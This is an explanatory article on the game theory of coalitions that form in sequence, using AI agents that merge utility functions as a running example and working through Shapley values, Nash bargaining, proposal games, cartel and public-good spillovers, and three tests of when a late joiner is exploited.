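# Sequential coalition formation among AI agents and the exploitation of late joiners

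## Coalitions, mergers and what it means to be exploited

Coalition formation is the branch of game theory that deals with which agents join forces, in what order, and how they divide the proceeds. Economists use it to study cartels, customs unions, lobbies and political parties. The same questions come up for AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue goals over many steps and control their own resources. Suppose that three of them, A, B and C, would do better by pooling their resources. A and B might combine first and approach C afterwards, so that C faces one large partner instead of two small ones. C might then join on poor terms or not at all. It might also end up better off than A and B, because some mergers benefit outsiders more than the agents that merge.

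Game theorists study coalitions using two approaches. In the cooperative approach, as Serrano explains in *Cooperative Games* (2007), they take groups and their possible payoffs as given and work out what each member will, or should, receive. In the noncooperative approach, they model individual offers and replies. This can capture the details of a negotiation, but the predictions can change when a detail changes. The order of joining is one such detail, so the theory of coalitions that form in sequence uses both approaches.

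### How AI agents could merge

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, gave the basic recipe. Two AIs build a third that tries to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. A utility function is a rule that scores every possible outcome by how much the agent wants it. If A scores an outcome U_A and B scores it U_B, the successor ranks outcomes by

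w_A × U_A + w_B × U_B,

where the weights w_A and w_B fix how much each parent's goal counts.

The wiki entry *Values handshakes* reproduces an example by the writer Scott Alexander, in which an AI that wants paperclips and an AI that wants thumbtacks settle on a 60-40 mix. Adding two mines to the example shows how a merger can produce more than a treaty. The first mine can yield 10 paperclips or 12 thumbtacks, and the second 4 paperclips or 12 thumbtacks. Under a treaty that gives each AI half of each mine, they end up with 7 paperclips and 12 thumbtacks. A merged successor that weights paperclips at 0.6 and thumbtacks at 0.4 scores the first mine at 6 for paperclips and 4.8 for thumbtacks, and the second at 2.4 and 4.8. It therefore uses the first mine for paperclips and the second for thumbtacks, making 10 paperclips and 12 thumbtacks, which is three more paperclips than under the treaty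 and the same number of thumbtacks.

The recipe has known defects. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, showed that a plain weighted sum can waste possible gains when the builders hold different beliefs, and Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, described cases in which one AI would refuse to merge on such terms. Whether AI agents would merge in practice is also disputed. The essay *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* argues that they would. Calculating who gains and who loses requires only the assumption that they could merge.

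### What a coalition can secure

*Coalition Formation* (Ray and Vohra, 2013) defines a coalition as a group that can coordinate agreements among its members while dealing noncooperatively with everyone else. A merger is the extreme case, in which the members permanently give up separate action. If A and B join while C is still separate, A and B are the early coalition and C is the outsider. If C joins later, it is a late joiner, and the three form the grand coalition.

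The worth of a coalition is the total payoff it can secure and divide among its members. Here is a complete list of worths for three interchangeable agents:

| Coalition | Worth | Average worth per member |
|---|---|---|
| Any one agent alone | 10 | 10 |
| Any two agents | 50 | 25 |
| All three agents | 96 | 32 |

Game theorists call such a list a characteristic function. It rests on two assumptions. The first is that payoffs are transferable, meaning members can pass some unit, such as money or computing power, to one another one for one. The second is that a coalition's worth does not depend on what outsiders do, so C alone has 10 whether or not A and B have formed a coalition.

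Average worth determines whether anyone can object to an equal split. Ray shows in *Lecture Notes on Binding Agreements* that, among interchangeable agents, some division of the total gives no smaller group a reason to leave exactly when no smaller group has a higher average worth than the grand coalition. The table meets that condition, since an equal split gives each agent 32 and a pair that leaves gets only 25 each. Serrano's majority game does not meet it. One agent alone gets 0 there, and any two get 1, the same as all three, so some pair can always improve on whatever the three agree. Because the table doesn't have this problem, any harm to C must come from the order in which the agents join.

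### When a merger changes the outsider's position

A coalition's worth often depends on how the outsiders are grouped. For example, a cartel's profit depends on how many rivals it has. Describing such cases requires the coalition structure, the full list of who is grouped with whom. Three agents have five possible structures: all apart, three ways of pairing two and leaving one, and all together. A partition function gives the worth of every coalition in every structure.

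| Coalition structure | Worths in a cartel market | Worths under rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C all apart | 9, 9 and 9 | 10, 10 and 10 |
| A with B; C apart | 16 for the pair, 16 for C | 50 for the pair, 4 for C |
| A with C; B apart | 16 for the pair, 16 for B | 50 for the pair, 10 for B |
| B with C; A apart | 16 for the pair, 16 for A | 50 for the pair, 10 for A |
| All together | 36 | 96 |

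The cartel column follows a formula in Ray and Vohra's survey. Sellers of an identical product choose how much to produce, and a group of merged sellers acts as one. With demand and costs chosen to give round numbers, each separate seller or cartel earns 144/(m + 1)², where m is the total number of separate sellers and cartels. Three sellers earn 9 each, two earn 16 each, and a monopoly earns 36. When A and B merge, their joint profit falls from 18 to 16, while C's profit rises from 9 to 16. A and B cut output to raise the price, and C sells at the higher price without cutting its own output.

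C's gain of 7 is a spillover, or what economists call an externality: the effect of one group's merging on the payoff of an agent outside it. The rivalry column has a negative spillover, because A and B together crowd C out of something it needs and C's payoff drops from 10 to 4. No other pairing in that column hurts the agent outside it. De Clippel and Serrano (2005), in *Marginal Contributions and Externalities in the Value*, treat the characteristic function as the special case in which all spillovers are zero.

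An older solution kept the characteristic function and assumed that outsiders would do as much harm as they could to any group that broke away. Ray objects that outsiders have no reason to do that much harm. An agent's fallback is what it can credibly expect if talks fail. A firm could in principle drive its only rival's profit to zero, but a rival that breaks off talks can credibly expect ordinary competition, so it will reject any agreement that pays less than competing would.

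### Fallbacks and the Nash split

Suppose that A and B from the first table have merged and now negotiate with C. They have 96 to divide if they reach a deal, but if the talks fail, the pair has 50 and C has 10. The surplus is the total minus these two fallbacks, or 96 − 50 − 10 = 36.

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, derived a division from a few conditions. The bargain must leave no way for both sides to gain more. Removing options that the two sides would not have chosen must not change the result. Bargainers in symmetrical positions must gain equally, because they are assumed to be equally skilled. The only division that meets these conditions in every such problem is the one that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks. With transferable payoffs, this is an equal split of the surplus. Gains of 18 and 18 multiply to 324, while gains of 20 and 16 multiply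 to 320. So the pair gets 50 + 18 = 68, or 34 each for A and B, and C gets 10 + 18 = 28.

Nash confined the argument to cases where neither side can affect the other's well-being without its consent. That condition fails in the rivalry column before the talks start, because the merger of A and B lowers C's fallback to 4. By the same arithmetic, C then gets 4 + (96 − 50 − 4)/2 = 25.

The split also depends on the protocol, the rule that sets who proposes, who responds and in what order. If the merged pair makes C a single final offer, C will accept anything above 10, so the pair keeps nearly 86. If C makes the final offer instead, C keeps nearly 46. If a coin toss decides who makes the offer, C gets 28 on average, which is again the Nash figure. Ray and Vohra describe two protocols that recur in the literature. In the uniform protocol, every eligible agent is equally likely to propose. In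 the rejector-proposes protocol, the first agent to reject an offer makes the next one, which gives a reluctant agent considerably more power.

Whether the members of a coalition can bargain again depends on the type of agreement they sign. An irreversible agreement removes them from the bargaining. If A and B sign one at 50, C gets only its 10 and the other 36 units are never produced. Signatories can change or expand a renegotiable agreement if they all consent, so A and B can later admit C on the terms just worked out. An AI merger can be permanent for its members and still renegotiable in this sense, as long as the successor can make a deal with C.

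Ray and Vohra separate the formation of a coalition from the enforcement of its agreements, and they assume that a coalition carries out the joint actions it has agreed on. Most models of sequential coalition formation make the same assumption. The exceptions are models in which a winning coalition turns on its own members, which are designed to study what happens when promises are not binding.

### The Shapley value

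Whether 28 is a poor deal for C depends on what C would have received if nobody had moved first. The usual benchmark is the Shapley value. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes it as an agent's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. This is the amount the agent adds, on average, when agents join one at a time in random order.

In the first table, an agent adds 10 to the coalition's worth if it arrives first, 50 − 10 = 40 if it arrives second, and 96 − 50 = 46 if it arrives third. Each position is equally likely, so each agent's value is (10 + 40 + 46)/3 = 32.

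The values in this example are equal, but Shapley values can differ. In one of Shapley's own examples, one trader owns a left glove, two others own a right glove each, and a complete pair sells for one dollar. The owner of the left glove adds a dollar unless they arrive first, so their value is 2/3. The other two get 1/6 each. An unequal division may therefore reflect unequal contributions. It needs another explanation only when agents who contribute the same receive different amounts. Shapley first derived the value from axioms that include symmetry, the rule that two agents who add the same to every coalition should receive the same.

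With spillovers, the Shapley value is harder to pin down, because the worth that an arriving agent adds may depend on how those still waiting are grouped. *Complexity of Computing the Shapley Value in Games with Externalities* (2019) deals with five competing extensions of the value, which can disagree. In the rivalry column, if C arrives first, it adds 10 if A and B are counted as apart, or 4 if they are counted as joined. Using 10 gives C a value of 32, and using 4 gives it (4 + 40 + 46)/3 = 30. De Clippel and Serrano proved bounds that apply to any rule that ignores agents' names, hands out the whole total, and never pays an agent less when its contributions rise. Each agent must get an amount between its values on the most pessimistic and the most optimistic assumptions about how others group themselves. For C those bounds are 30 and 32, and the 25 it gets as a late joiner under rivalry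 is below both.

### Three tests of exploitation

People use the word "exploited" for several different complaints. Three of them matter for coalitions that form in sequence:

1. **The peer test.** Does the late joiner get less than other agents that contribute as much?
2. **The joint-bargain test.** Does it get less than it would have if all the agents had bargained at once?
3. **The starting-point test.** Does it get less than it had before anyone merged?

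An agent fails a test when the answer is yes. In the first table, with A and B merging before they admit C, the results are mixed:

| Test | C receives | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer | 28 | 34 for A or B | Fails |
| Joint-bargain | 28 | 32 | Fails |
| Starting-point | 28 | 10 | Passes |

C has nearly tripled its payoff but has still lost 4 units because of the order of events, 2 to A and 2 to B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on exploitation distinguishes harmful exploitation, which leaves the victim worse off than before, from mutually beneficial exploitation. An agent that fails only the peer and joint-bargain tests is exploited in the mutually beneficial sense, and it would be making a mistake if it refused the deal when its only alternative is to stay at 10.

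Given fallbacks of 50 and 10, the split treats both sides alike, and Nash himself called such solutions "fair bargains". C can still object to the fallbacks. The pair has 50 to fall back on only because A and B dealt with each other before they dealt with C, and B and C could have done the same to A. The joint-bargain test removes that accident by comparing the outcome with a hypothetical negotiation in which all three bargain simultaneously. *Second Thoughts on Property Relations and Exploitation* (Roemer, 1989) uses the same general type of hypothetical, but with equal property instead of simultaneous bargaining. It defines a group as exploited only if the group would be better off withdrawing with an equal per-head share of society's productive assets, while the rest would be worse off withdrawing with theirs.

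The tests are not fully independent. When all agents are interchangeable and the grand coalition yields the largest total, an agent that earns less than every other agent also earns less than an equal share of that total. An agent that fails the peer test against everyone therefore fails the joint-bargain test too. But agents can fail the joint-bargain test without failing the peer test. For example, if three sellers in the cartel market never merge, they earn 9 each, less than the 12 each would earn under a joint agreement.

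An agent that is invited late does not necessarily fail the starting-point test. If A and B shut C out in the first table, C keeps its 10 and is no worse off than at the start. Under rivalry, the same exclusion leaves C with 4. In the cartel market, if A and B merge irreversibly, the early movers fail all three tests. They end with 8 each, which is less than C's 16, the 12 each would get from a joint bargain, and the 9 each started with.

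## Who is left out when the first coalition is final

In the cartel market, A and B lose by merging because of a spillover. Without spillovers, a merger leaves the worth of every outside group unchanged. Outsiders can still lose, because the agents they might have joined are no longer available. How much they lose depends on which coalition forms first, and so far we have only assumed that A and B move first. If any agent can approach any other, the agents' choices determine the order.

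### The proposal game

The standard model comes from Chatterjee, Dutta and colleagues (1993), in *A Noncooperative Theory of Coalitional Bargaining*. It has four steps:

1. A proposer names a group that includes itself, and a division of that group's worth.
2. The other members of the group answer in turn, and each accepts or rejects.
3. If they all accept, the coalition forms and its members leave the game for good. The remaining agents start again among themselves.
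4. If one of them rejects, a round passes, and the first agent to reject makes the next proposal.

Agents value later payoffs less, so one unit next round is worth δ units now, where the discount factor δ is between 0 and 1. Most results in this literature concern patient agents, whose δ is close to 1, because a single delay then reduces a payoff too little to explain large differences between payoffs.

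Rogna, in *Coalition Formation and Bargaining Protocols*, compares this game with a 1996 version by the economist Akira Okada, which uses the uniform protocol and so picks every proposer at random. Baron and Ferejohn had used the same rule in 1989 to model a legislature that divides a budget by majority vote. Ray (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Coalition Formation*, shows that majority voting fits this game if every majority is treated as a coalition that can take the whole budget.

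These models usually restrict agents to stationary strategies. An agent's offers and answers can then depend only on which agents are still free, the current offer and who rejected the previous one.

### A prize that any two agents can take

In Serrano's majority game, any two of A, B and C can take the whole prize of 1. The outcome depends heavily on the protocol, and Ray and Vohra solve the game under both protocols.

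In the protocol where the rejector proposes next, a proposer gets some amount x. An agent that rejects an offer will get x one round later, which is worth δx now, so it accepts δx or more. The proposer needs only one partner, and would have to give up another δx to include a second, with no gain. The proposer therefore keeps x = 1 − δx, which gives x = 1/(1 + δ). With δ at 0.9, the proposer gets 0.526, its partner 0.474 and the third agent 0. As δ approaches 1, the split approaches 1/2, 1/2 and 0.

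Under random draws, an agent that rejects goes back into a draw with the other two. All three have the same prospects there and some coalition will take the whole prize, so each can expect 1/3. An agent therefore accepts δ/3, and the proposer keeps 1 − δ/3. As δ approaches 1, the split approaches 2/3 for the proposer, 1/3 for its partner and 0 for the agent left out.

The difference comes from what happens to an agent that rejects an offer. If rejectors propose next, that agent is certain to join the next coalition and receive the proposer's share. If the next proposer is drawn at random, the agent has one chance in three of proposing, one in three of being chosen as a partner and one in three of getting nothing. The risk of exclusion makes it accept less. The effect is larger with more agents. When 101 agents divide a prize by majority, a randomly drawn proposer can win over 50 partners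 by offering each about 1/101 and keep 51/101, slightly more than half. If rejectors propose next, the 51 members get about 1/51 each.

The outsider gets 0 under either protocol. It fails the peer test, and it fails the joint-bargain test because its Shapley value is 1/3. It passes the starting-point test only because it had nothing to lose. Under random draws, the partner gets its Shapley value of 1/3, but it fails the peer test despite being in the first coalition, because the proposer gets twice as much for the same contribution.

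### Choosing partners by average worth

The same reasoning predicts which coalition forms when worth varies with size. Suppose that the agents are interchangeable and that rejectors propose next. A proposer who wants a coalition of s members must pay δx to each of s − 1 partners. If v(s) is the coalition's worth, the proposer keeps

x = v(s) − (s − 1)δx, which gives x = v(s)/(1 + (s − 1)δ).

As δ approaches 1, this approaches v(s)/s, the average worth per member. Patient partners can insist on nearly as much as the proposer gets, so the proposer looks for the coalition size with the largest equal share, even if another size has a larger total worth. Once that coalition has left, the remaining agents face the same choice among themselves. Ray and Vohra show that repeating this step predicts the whole coalition structure.

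Here is an example with five agents:

| Size of coalition | Worth | Average worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 14 | 2.8 |

Three agents form the first coalition and get 3 each. The last two would get 1 each alone or 1.5 each as a pair, so they pair up. The five agents earn 12 in total but could have earned 14 together. Compared with an equal split of 14, the first three gain 0.2 each (0.6 in total) and the last two lose 1.3 each (2.6 in total). The difference of 2 is value that nobody gets. The late pair's payoffs fail the peer and joint-bargain tests but pass the starting-point test, since each agent began with 1 and ends with 1.5.

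The last two agents are left out even though including them could leave everyone at least as well off. If all five joined and the first three still got 3 each, 5 units would remain, or 2.5 for each of the other two. But at the start, no one knows which agents will be the last two. Any agent who receives an offer can reject it and propose a coalition of three, so a proposer who invites all four others must offer each of them about 3. That leaves the proposer with 14 − 12 = 2, compared with 3 in a coalition of three. By the time the two outsiders know they are outsiders and would accept 2.5, the other three have left.

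The last two agents are left out partly because all the agents are patient. By the formula above, the first proposer prefers a coalition of three only if δ is above 0.625. At δ = 0.5, each partner accepts 2.33, so the proposer invites everyone and keeps 4.67 rather than inviting two and keeping 4.33. All four partners then get more than the 1.5 left for the last two when agents are patient.

Without spillovers, average worth never rises from one coalition to the next. Let S be the first coalition to form and T the next. All the members of T were free when S formed, and T's worth was the same then, because without spillovers it does not depend on whether S exists. If T had the higher average, the proposer would have chosen a coalition of T's size instead of S. The same argument applies to every later pair of coalitions. Interchangeable agents therefore never gain by holding back when there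 are no spillovers, but they may gain when spillovers can raise T's worth after S has formed.

### When all the agents join at once

Ray and Vohra also give a condition for the grand coalition to form immediately, whoever proposes first: no smaller group may have a higher worth per member. To see why, suppose every proposer invites everyone. Patient agents then expect an equal share of the total, and each would accept that amount from any proposer. If some smaller group has a higher worth per member, one of its members can give its partners that same amount, leave everyone else out and keep more for itself.

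The condition is necessary under any protocol that gives a rejector some chance of proposing next, and it applies to unequal agents as well as interchangeable ones. It is also sufficient when rejectors always propose next and when each proposer is drawn at random. Ray and Vohra leave open whether it is sufficient under protocols between these two.

The first table in the previous section meets the condition, so A and B have no reason to form a pair if mergers are final. C received only 28 because A and B could merge and still make a deal with C afterwards.

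When the condition fails, free bargaining wastes part of the total even though every agent knows everything and any group can sign a binding contract. In *Binding Agreements II*, Ray (2006) explains that adding a member may raise the total, but the new member can reject the offer and make its own, so the proposer has to offer it a larger share. If only one agent could ever make offers, it would invite everyone who added to the total, because it would keep the whole gain.

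An example from Ray and Vohra makes this exact. Any two of three agents can produce 1, and all three can produce 1 + e, where e is between 0 and 0.5. A random draw picks a ringleader, who chooses the coalition. The members divide a fraction k of the worth equally, and the ringleader keeps the rest. A pair gives the ringleader 1 − k/2, and all three give it (1 + e)(1 − 2k/3). The second amount is larger when k is below

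6e/(1 + 4e).

With e at 0.2, the threshold is 2/3:

| Fraction divided equally | Ringleader's payoff in a pair | Ringleader's payoff with all three | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.2 | All three |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.8 | All three |
| 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | Either |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | A pair |

If the members must share everything equally, the ringleader takes one partner and the third agent gets nothing. If they must share only half equally, the ringleader gets 0.8 and the other two get 0.2 each. This coalition is very unequal, but the agent who would have been left out is better off in it. Before the draw, all three would prefer it too, because each can expect 0.4 instead of 1/3. A rule that protects members from their own ringleader can therefore cause an outsider to be excluded.

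### Agents that contribute different amounts

When agents are not interchangeable, the result also depends on who proposes first. In one of Ray's examples, A and B can produce 3 together, all three agents can produce 4, and no other group can produce anything. If A or B proposes first, it invites only the other, because half of 3 is more than a third of 4, and C gets nothing. If C proposes first, it offers A and B the 1.5 each that they could get without it and keeps the remaining 1, which is the amount it adds by joining them.

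An agent can be shut out even when some division of the total would satisfy everyone. Ray describes an employer who can produce 1 with either of two workers and 1.3 with both, while the workers produce nothing on their own. If the employer took 1 and each worker took 0.15, no smaller group could do better by leaving. But if the agent who rejects an offer makes the next one, a patient worker can hold out for about 0.5. The employer would then keep only 0.3 after hiring both workers but 0.5 after hiring one, so it hires one and the other gets nothing. It would hire both only if the second worker added at least 0.5.

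Being late can also help a weak agent. Suppose that any two of A, B and C can produce 100, that D can produce only 50 with any one of them, and that no other group produces anything. If D has to propose first, it must offer a partner nearly 50 and keep almost nothing, because two strong agents can get 50 each by pairing with each other. D does better to make an offer the others will reject, wait for two of the strong agents to pair off, and then deal with the third, which has no other partner left. D and the third agent then get 25 each. The strong agent that pairs late receives half as much as its equals and fails the peer test, while D gains by waiting. Ray points out that the offer made to be rejected is partly an artefact of the rules, since D would pass if it could. Rogna reports that delays of this kind disappear in Okada's version, where rejecting an offer no longer gives an agent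 the right to make the next one.

### How much depends on the assumptions

With three or more agents, dropping the restriction to stationary strategies allows almost any outcome. Ray illustrates this with a prize that all three agents must agree to divide. Suppose they expect A to get everything, and expect whoever rejects an improper offer to get the whole prize in the next round. If B proposes some other division, A and C will each reject less than δ. B can't give both of them that much if δ is above 1/2, so one of them rejects the offer and B gets nothing. B may as well propose what everyone expects. The same threats can support any other division, including one that throws part of the prize away.

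Rogna explains that Chatterjee and colleagues proved a general version. If combining two groups never lowers their total worth, sufficiently patient agents can sustain any division that gives each at least what it would have alone. In the game where any two agents can take the prize, this includes a split of 1/3 each. The prediction that the outsider gets 0 therefore applies to agents that ignore most of the past. Agents that remember who tried to shut out whom could protect the third agent, but they could also sustain a division that gives one agent everything. Rogna notes that Chatterjee and colleagues defended stationary strategies mainly for keeping the analysis manageable and leading to a single answer.

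Even with stationary strategies, small differences in behaviour can change the payoffs. The split of 2/3, 1/3 and 0 under random draws assumes that proposers choose their partners by lot, even if a candidate has just rejected an offer. If proposers instead always avoid the agent that rejected last, rejecting leaves an agent with only a one-in-three chance of proposing. A patient partner therefore accepts a third of what the proposer keeps, and the split becomes 3/4, 1/4 and 0. If proposers always include the last rejector, the split is 1/2, 1/2 and 0. All three patterns are equilibria under the same protocol.

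The protocol also affects how often exclusion happens. Suppose that any two of three agents can produce 1 and all three can produce 1.4. A pair then produces 0.5 per agent, while all three produce about 0.47 per agent, so a pair always forms if whoever rejects an offer proposes next. If the next proposer is instead drawn at random, Ray finds an equilibrium in which patient proposers invite everyone three times in four, paying each partner 0.4 and keeping 0.6. They can't invite everyone every time, because each agent would then expect about 0.47 and a proposer would gain by inviting only one partner.

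In the employer's case, a small change in the protocol can reverse the result. Suppose that a worker who rejects an offer proposes next with probability 0.9 instead of 1, and that any other proposer leaves that worker out when possible. A worker who holds out now risks losing the job to the other worker. The employer faces no such risk, because every productive coalition needs the employer. Workers therefore accept less, and each worker's price settles at 0.3, the amount a second worker adds. When the agents are very patient, the employer almost always hires both workers at that price and keeps 0.7.

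## How gains and losses to outsiders decide who is exploited

Interchangeable agents gain nothing by waiting unless there are spillovers, meaning that a coalition changes the payoffs of agents outside it. Agents all want to be left out of an early coalition if it raises outsiders' payoffs, and they all want to avoid being left out if it lowers them. Spillovers also make offers harder to judge, because an agent has to predict how the others will group themselves before it can answer.

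### Predicting how the rest will group

Bloch (1996) adapted the proposal game to this problem in *Sequential Formation of Coalitions in Games with Externalities and Fixed Payoff Division*. The sequence of moves is the same, and agents take turns in a fixed order, but the proposer names only the members because a fixed rule, such as equal shares, divides the coalition's worth.

Fixed shares simplify the game, but they can also leave it without a stationary equilibrium. Bloch shows that this happens when, for example, A most wants to pair with B, B with C, and C with A, and that the problem disappears if the agents can bargain over the shares. When the agents are interchangeable, they all want the same size of coalition, so they only have to choose sizes. The first agent picks the size of its coalition, the next free agent picks the size of its own, and so on until every agent is in a coalition.

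Ray and Vohra (1999), in *A Theory of Endogenous Coalition Structures*, kept the spillovers and let the agents bargain over shares again. As in the game without spillovers, patient and interchangeable agents share almost equally if they accept every offer at once, so equal shares no longer have to be assumed. Their method for predicting the coalition structure works backwards:

1. Start with every situation in which only one agent is left. That agent stands alone.
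2. Go back to the situations with two agents left, then three, and so on. For each size that the next coalition could have, the earlier calculations already show which coalitions would follow it.
3. Find the coalition's worth in that final structure and divide it by the number of members. The next coalition has the size with the highest predicted average worth, or the largest such size if there is a tie.
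4. On reaching the start, where nobody has left, read off the sizes in order.

Two cases with three agents illustrate the method. One is the cartel market from the first section, in which three sellers earn 9 each if they stay apart. The other is a public good, such as a flood barrier, which also protects agents who did not help build it. If all three build it together, each gets 12. If two build it, they get 7 each and the outsider gets 16. If they all act alone, each gets 6.

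| Step | Cartel market | Public good |
|---|---|---|
| One agent has left and the other two pair up | 8 each for the pair | 7 each for the pair |
| One agent has left and the other two stay apart | 9 each | 6 each |
| What the other two therefore do | Stay apart | Pair up |
| First agent's payoff if it leaves alone | 9 | 16 |
| Average worth if a pair forms first | 8 | 7 |
| Average worth if all three join | 12 | 12 |
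| Prediction | All three join | One stays out, then two pair up |

In both cases, an outsider facing a pair would get 16, and an equal share of the grand coalition's worth is 12. The outcomes differ because of what the last two agents do when one leaves. Two remaining sellers would rather compete than form a cartel, so a seller that walks out gets 9 instead of 12. With the public good, the remaining two would still build it, so the third can safely leave and get 16. Ray and Vohra use the same pair of cases to show why an agent must predict the whole chain of reactions. If sellers look ahead, A and B never make the irreversible merger that left both worse off.

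### When staying out pays

In the public-good case, the coalition members are exploited. Each gets 7 while the outsider gets 16, so they fail the peer test. The three agents together get 30 when they could have had 36. An equal share of 36 is 12, so the members also fail the joint-bargain test. They pass the starting-point test by 1 unit.

De Clippel and Serrano (2008), in *Bargaining, Coalitions and Externalities*, isolated the cause by removing the spillover from a similar example. All three agents together produce 24, and the three possible pairs produce 12, 13 and 14. An agent gets 9 if the other two pair up and nothing if all three act alone. Each coalition divides its worth by a version of the Shapley value. Whichever agent moves first stays out and takes 9, because it would get at most 8.5 by joining the others. When De Clippel and Serrano cut the outsider's 9 to 0 and changed nothing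 else, the coalition of all three became every agent's best option.

The outsider's advantage grows with the number of agents. Bloch applies his game to a cartel market with any number of firms. If the market contains K groups, counting each separate firm as a group, each member of a cartel of t firms earns

1/(t(K + 1)²)

in units that make the formula as simple as possible. A separate firm is a group with t = 1.

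Suppose there are six firms and the first commits to staying out. If the second also stays out, a cartel of the remaining four would earn its members 1/64 each. That is less than the 1/49 that each of six separate firms earns, so the four would not form it, and the second firm would get 1/49. If the second firm instead forms a cartel with the remaining four, each of the five gets 1/45. The second firm therefore chooses the cartel, and the first firm gets 1/9.

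| Outcome | Each cartel member | Each firm outside |
|---|---|---|
| No cartel | none | 1/49 (0.020) |
| Five firms in a cartel | 1/45 (0.022) | 1/9 (0.111) |
| All six in a cartel | 1/24 (0.042) | none |

The five cartel members keep the price up on their own, but each earns a fifth of what the outsider earns and only 9 per cent more than it would without a cartel. None of them can leave profitably, because the cartel would collapse without it. Bloch cites a 1983 result by the economists Salant, Switzer and Reynolds that a cartel in such a market is profitable only if it includes at least four fifths of the firms, so a cartel here needs at least five of the six. The first firm can stay out because it commits while the others can still form a profitable cartel without it.

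For n firms, Ray and Vohra give the number that stay out as the smallest whole number L, starting from 0, for which

n − L < (L + 2)² + 1.

All firms join the cartel if there are four or fewer. With 100 firms, 92 form the cartel and eight stay out. Each outsider earns 1/100 and each member earns 1/9,200, only slightly more than the 1/10,201 it would earn without a cartel. If all 100 had joined, each would have earned 1/400. Ray and Vohra also prove that this is the only equilibrium outcome in such a market when firms are patient and bargain freely over shares, so it does not depend on Bloch's fixed division.

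### When being left out hurts

Competing firms can also make agreements that don't raise prices, such as sharing a laboratory or a technical standard while still competing for customers. Bloch calls such groups associations and analysed them in a separate 1995 paper. An association lowers its members' costs, which makes them stronger rivals to outsiders, so the spillover is negative.

In a small example of such a market, five firms sell the same product at a price of 27 minus their total output. A firm's cost per unit is 10 minus the number of firms in its association, counting itself. Each firm chooses its own output and keeps its own profit.

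| Associations | Profit per firm in the larger association | Profit per firm outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate firms | none | 9 |
| Three firms and two firms | 13.4 | 7.1 |
| Four firms and one firm | 16 | 1 |
| All five firms | 13.4 | none |

When four firms associate, their unit cost falls to 6, while the fifth firm's is 9. The price is 10, so each member sells 4 units at a profit of 4 per unit, or 16 in total, and the outsider sells 1 unit at a profit of 1. Admitting the fifth firm would cut the members' unit cost by 1 more, but it would also give that firm the same unit cost as theirs, and each member's profit would drop from 16 to 13.4. They would not stop at three members either, because the other two firms would then form their own association.

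The first association therefore has four members. The fifth firm began with 9 and ends with 1, so it counts as exploited under all three tests, even though nobody has broken a promise to it or taken anything it owned. If the four members could reopen their agreement, the fifth firm would have to bargain for admission with a fallback of 1 instead of 9.

The pattern holds in larger markets of this kind. Suppose there are n firms, t of them form the first association and the rest form a second. The output of each firm in the first association rises and falls with

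t − (t² + (n − t)²)/(n + 1),

which is largest at t = (3n + 1)/4. About three quarters of the firms therefore associate first. With 101 firms, the first association has 76 members and the second has 25.

The first firm benefits from committing early in both types of market. In the cartel market, it gains by refusing to join anyone. In the association market, a firm that did this would earn a profit of 1 if the other four associated, so the first firm instead gains by forming a group that is large enough to be strong but still leaves someone out.

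### Open and exclusive membership

So far, a new member has needed the others' consent, which is called exclusive membership. Under open membership, any agent can join a coalition without asking. The economist Sang-Seung Yi compared rules of this kind in 1997. *Coalition Formation in Games with Externalities* (Montero, 2021) lists the model he used among games where all the agents choose at the same time.

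Open membership protects the outsider in the association market. The fifth firm joins because it gets 13.4 as a member and only 1 outside, and the first four also end with 13.4 each. That is 2.6 less than each would get in an exclusive association, but still more than with no association. The total rises from 65 to about 67.

The same rule can stop the association from forming if membership is costly. Suppose each member pays 5. Four firms that can keep the fifth out make 16 − 5 = 11 each, which is more than the 9 they start with. If they cannot keep it out, it joins and all five are left with 8.4. Firms that foresee this do not form the association, so all five keep 9. The fifth firm is still much better off than under exclusive membership, but the other four each miss out on a gain of 2.

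With positive spillovers, the right to join a coalition doesn't help an outsider, because it is better off outside. In the six-firm market, it would give up 1/9 for 1/24 by joining. The outcome depends on whether members can leave. If one firm can quit the cartel of five while the other four carry on, it gets 1/16 instead of 1/45. Members also gain by quitting a cartel of any other size from two to six, so none of them lasts. If a single departure dissolves the cartel, a firm that quits gets only 1/49 and has no reason to leave. One way to create this effect is to let a coalition form only if all its members have named exactly the same group. Freedom to leave therefore protects each member from being held to a bad agreement, but it also removes the small gain that the five had from cooperating.

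### When later coalitions do better

Working backwards gives a reliable prediction only if average worth does not rise from one coalition to the next in the order they form. It falls from 1/9 to 1/45 in the six-firm cartel market and from 16 to 1 in the association market. Ray and Vohra prove that, if this condition holds at every stage the game could reach, patient agents have an equilibrium in which every offer is accepted immediately and the predicted coalitions form. If the condition fails, an agent that expects more from a later coalition has no reason to accept a place in an earlier one, so no such equilibrium exists unless agents choose partners at random, and sometimes not even then.

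They illustrate the failure with five identical agents:

| Coalition structure | Payoff per agent |
|---|---|
| Four together, one alone | 1.5 for each of the four, 2 for the other |
| Three together, two together | 1 for each of the three, 4 for each of the two |
| Three together, two apart | 3.3 for each of the three, almost nothing for the others |
| Two together, three apart | 0.05 for each of the two, 3 for each of the others |
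| Anything else | Almost nothing |

The method predicts that four agents combine and leave one alone. The agent left alone gets 2 while the others get 1.5, so every agent would like to be the one left alone. An agent can't secure that role by leaving first, because three of the remaining four would then combine and it would get almost nothing. Instead, it has to stay in the talks and refuse to agree.

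Ray and Vohra find two equilibria of this kind. In one, a single agent makes offers it knows the others will reject, and the other four are willing to combine without it. In the other, two agents hold out. The remaining three combine for 1 each, and the two that held out then form a pair and get 4 each. All five agents have the same abilities and options. The three get 1 each because everyone expects them to give in.

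This second outcome can occur even when the condition holds. If the lone agent's payoff is cut from 2 to 1, the condition holds and the predicted coalition of four can form at once, but the equilibrium with two holdouts still exists. Ray and Vohra give a stricter condition that excludes such alternatives. The cartel market meets it, so the prediction for that market is unique.

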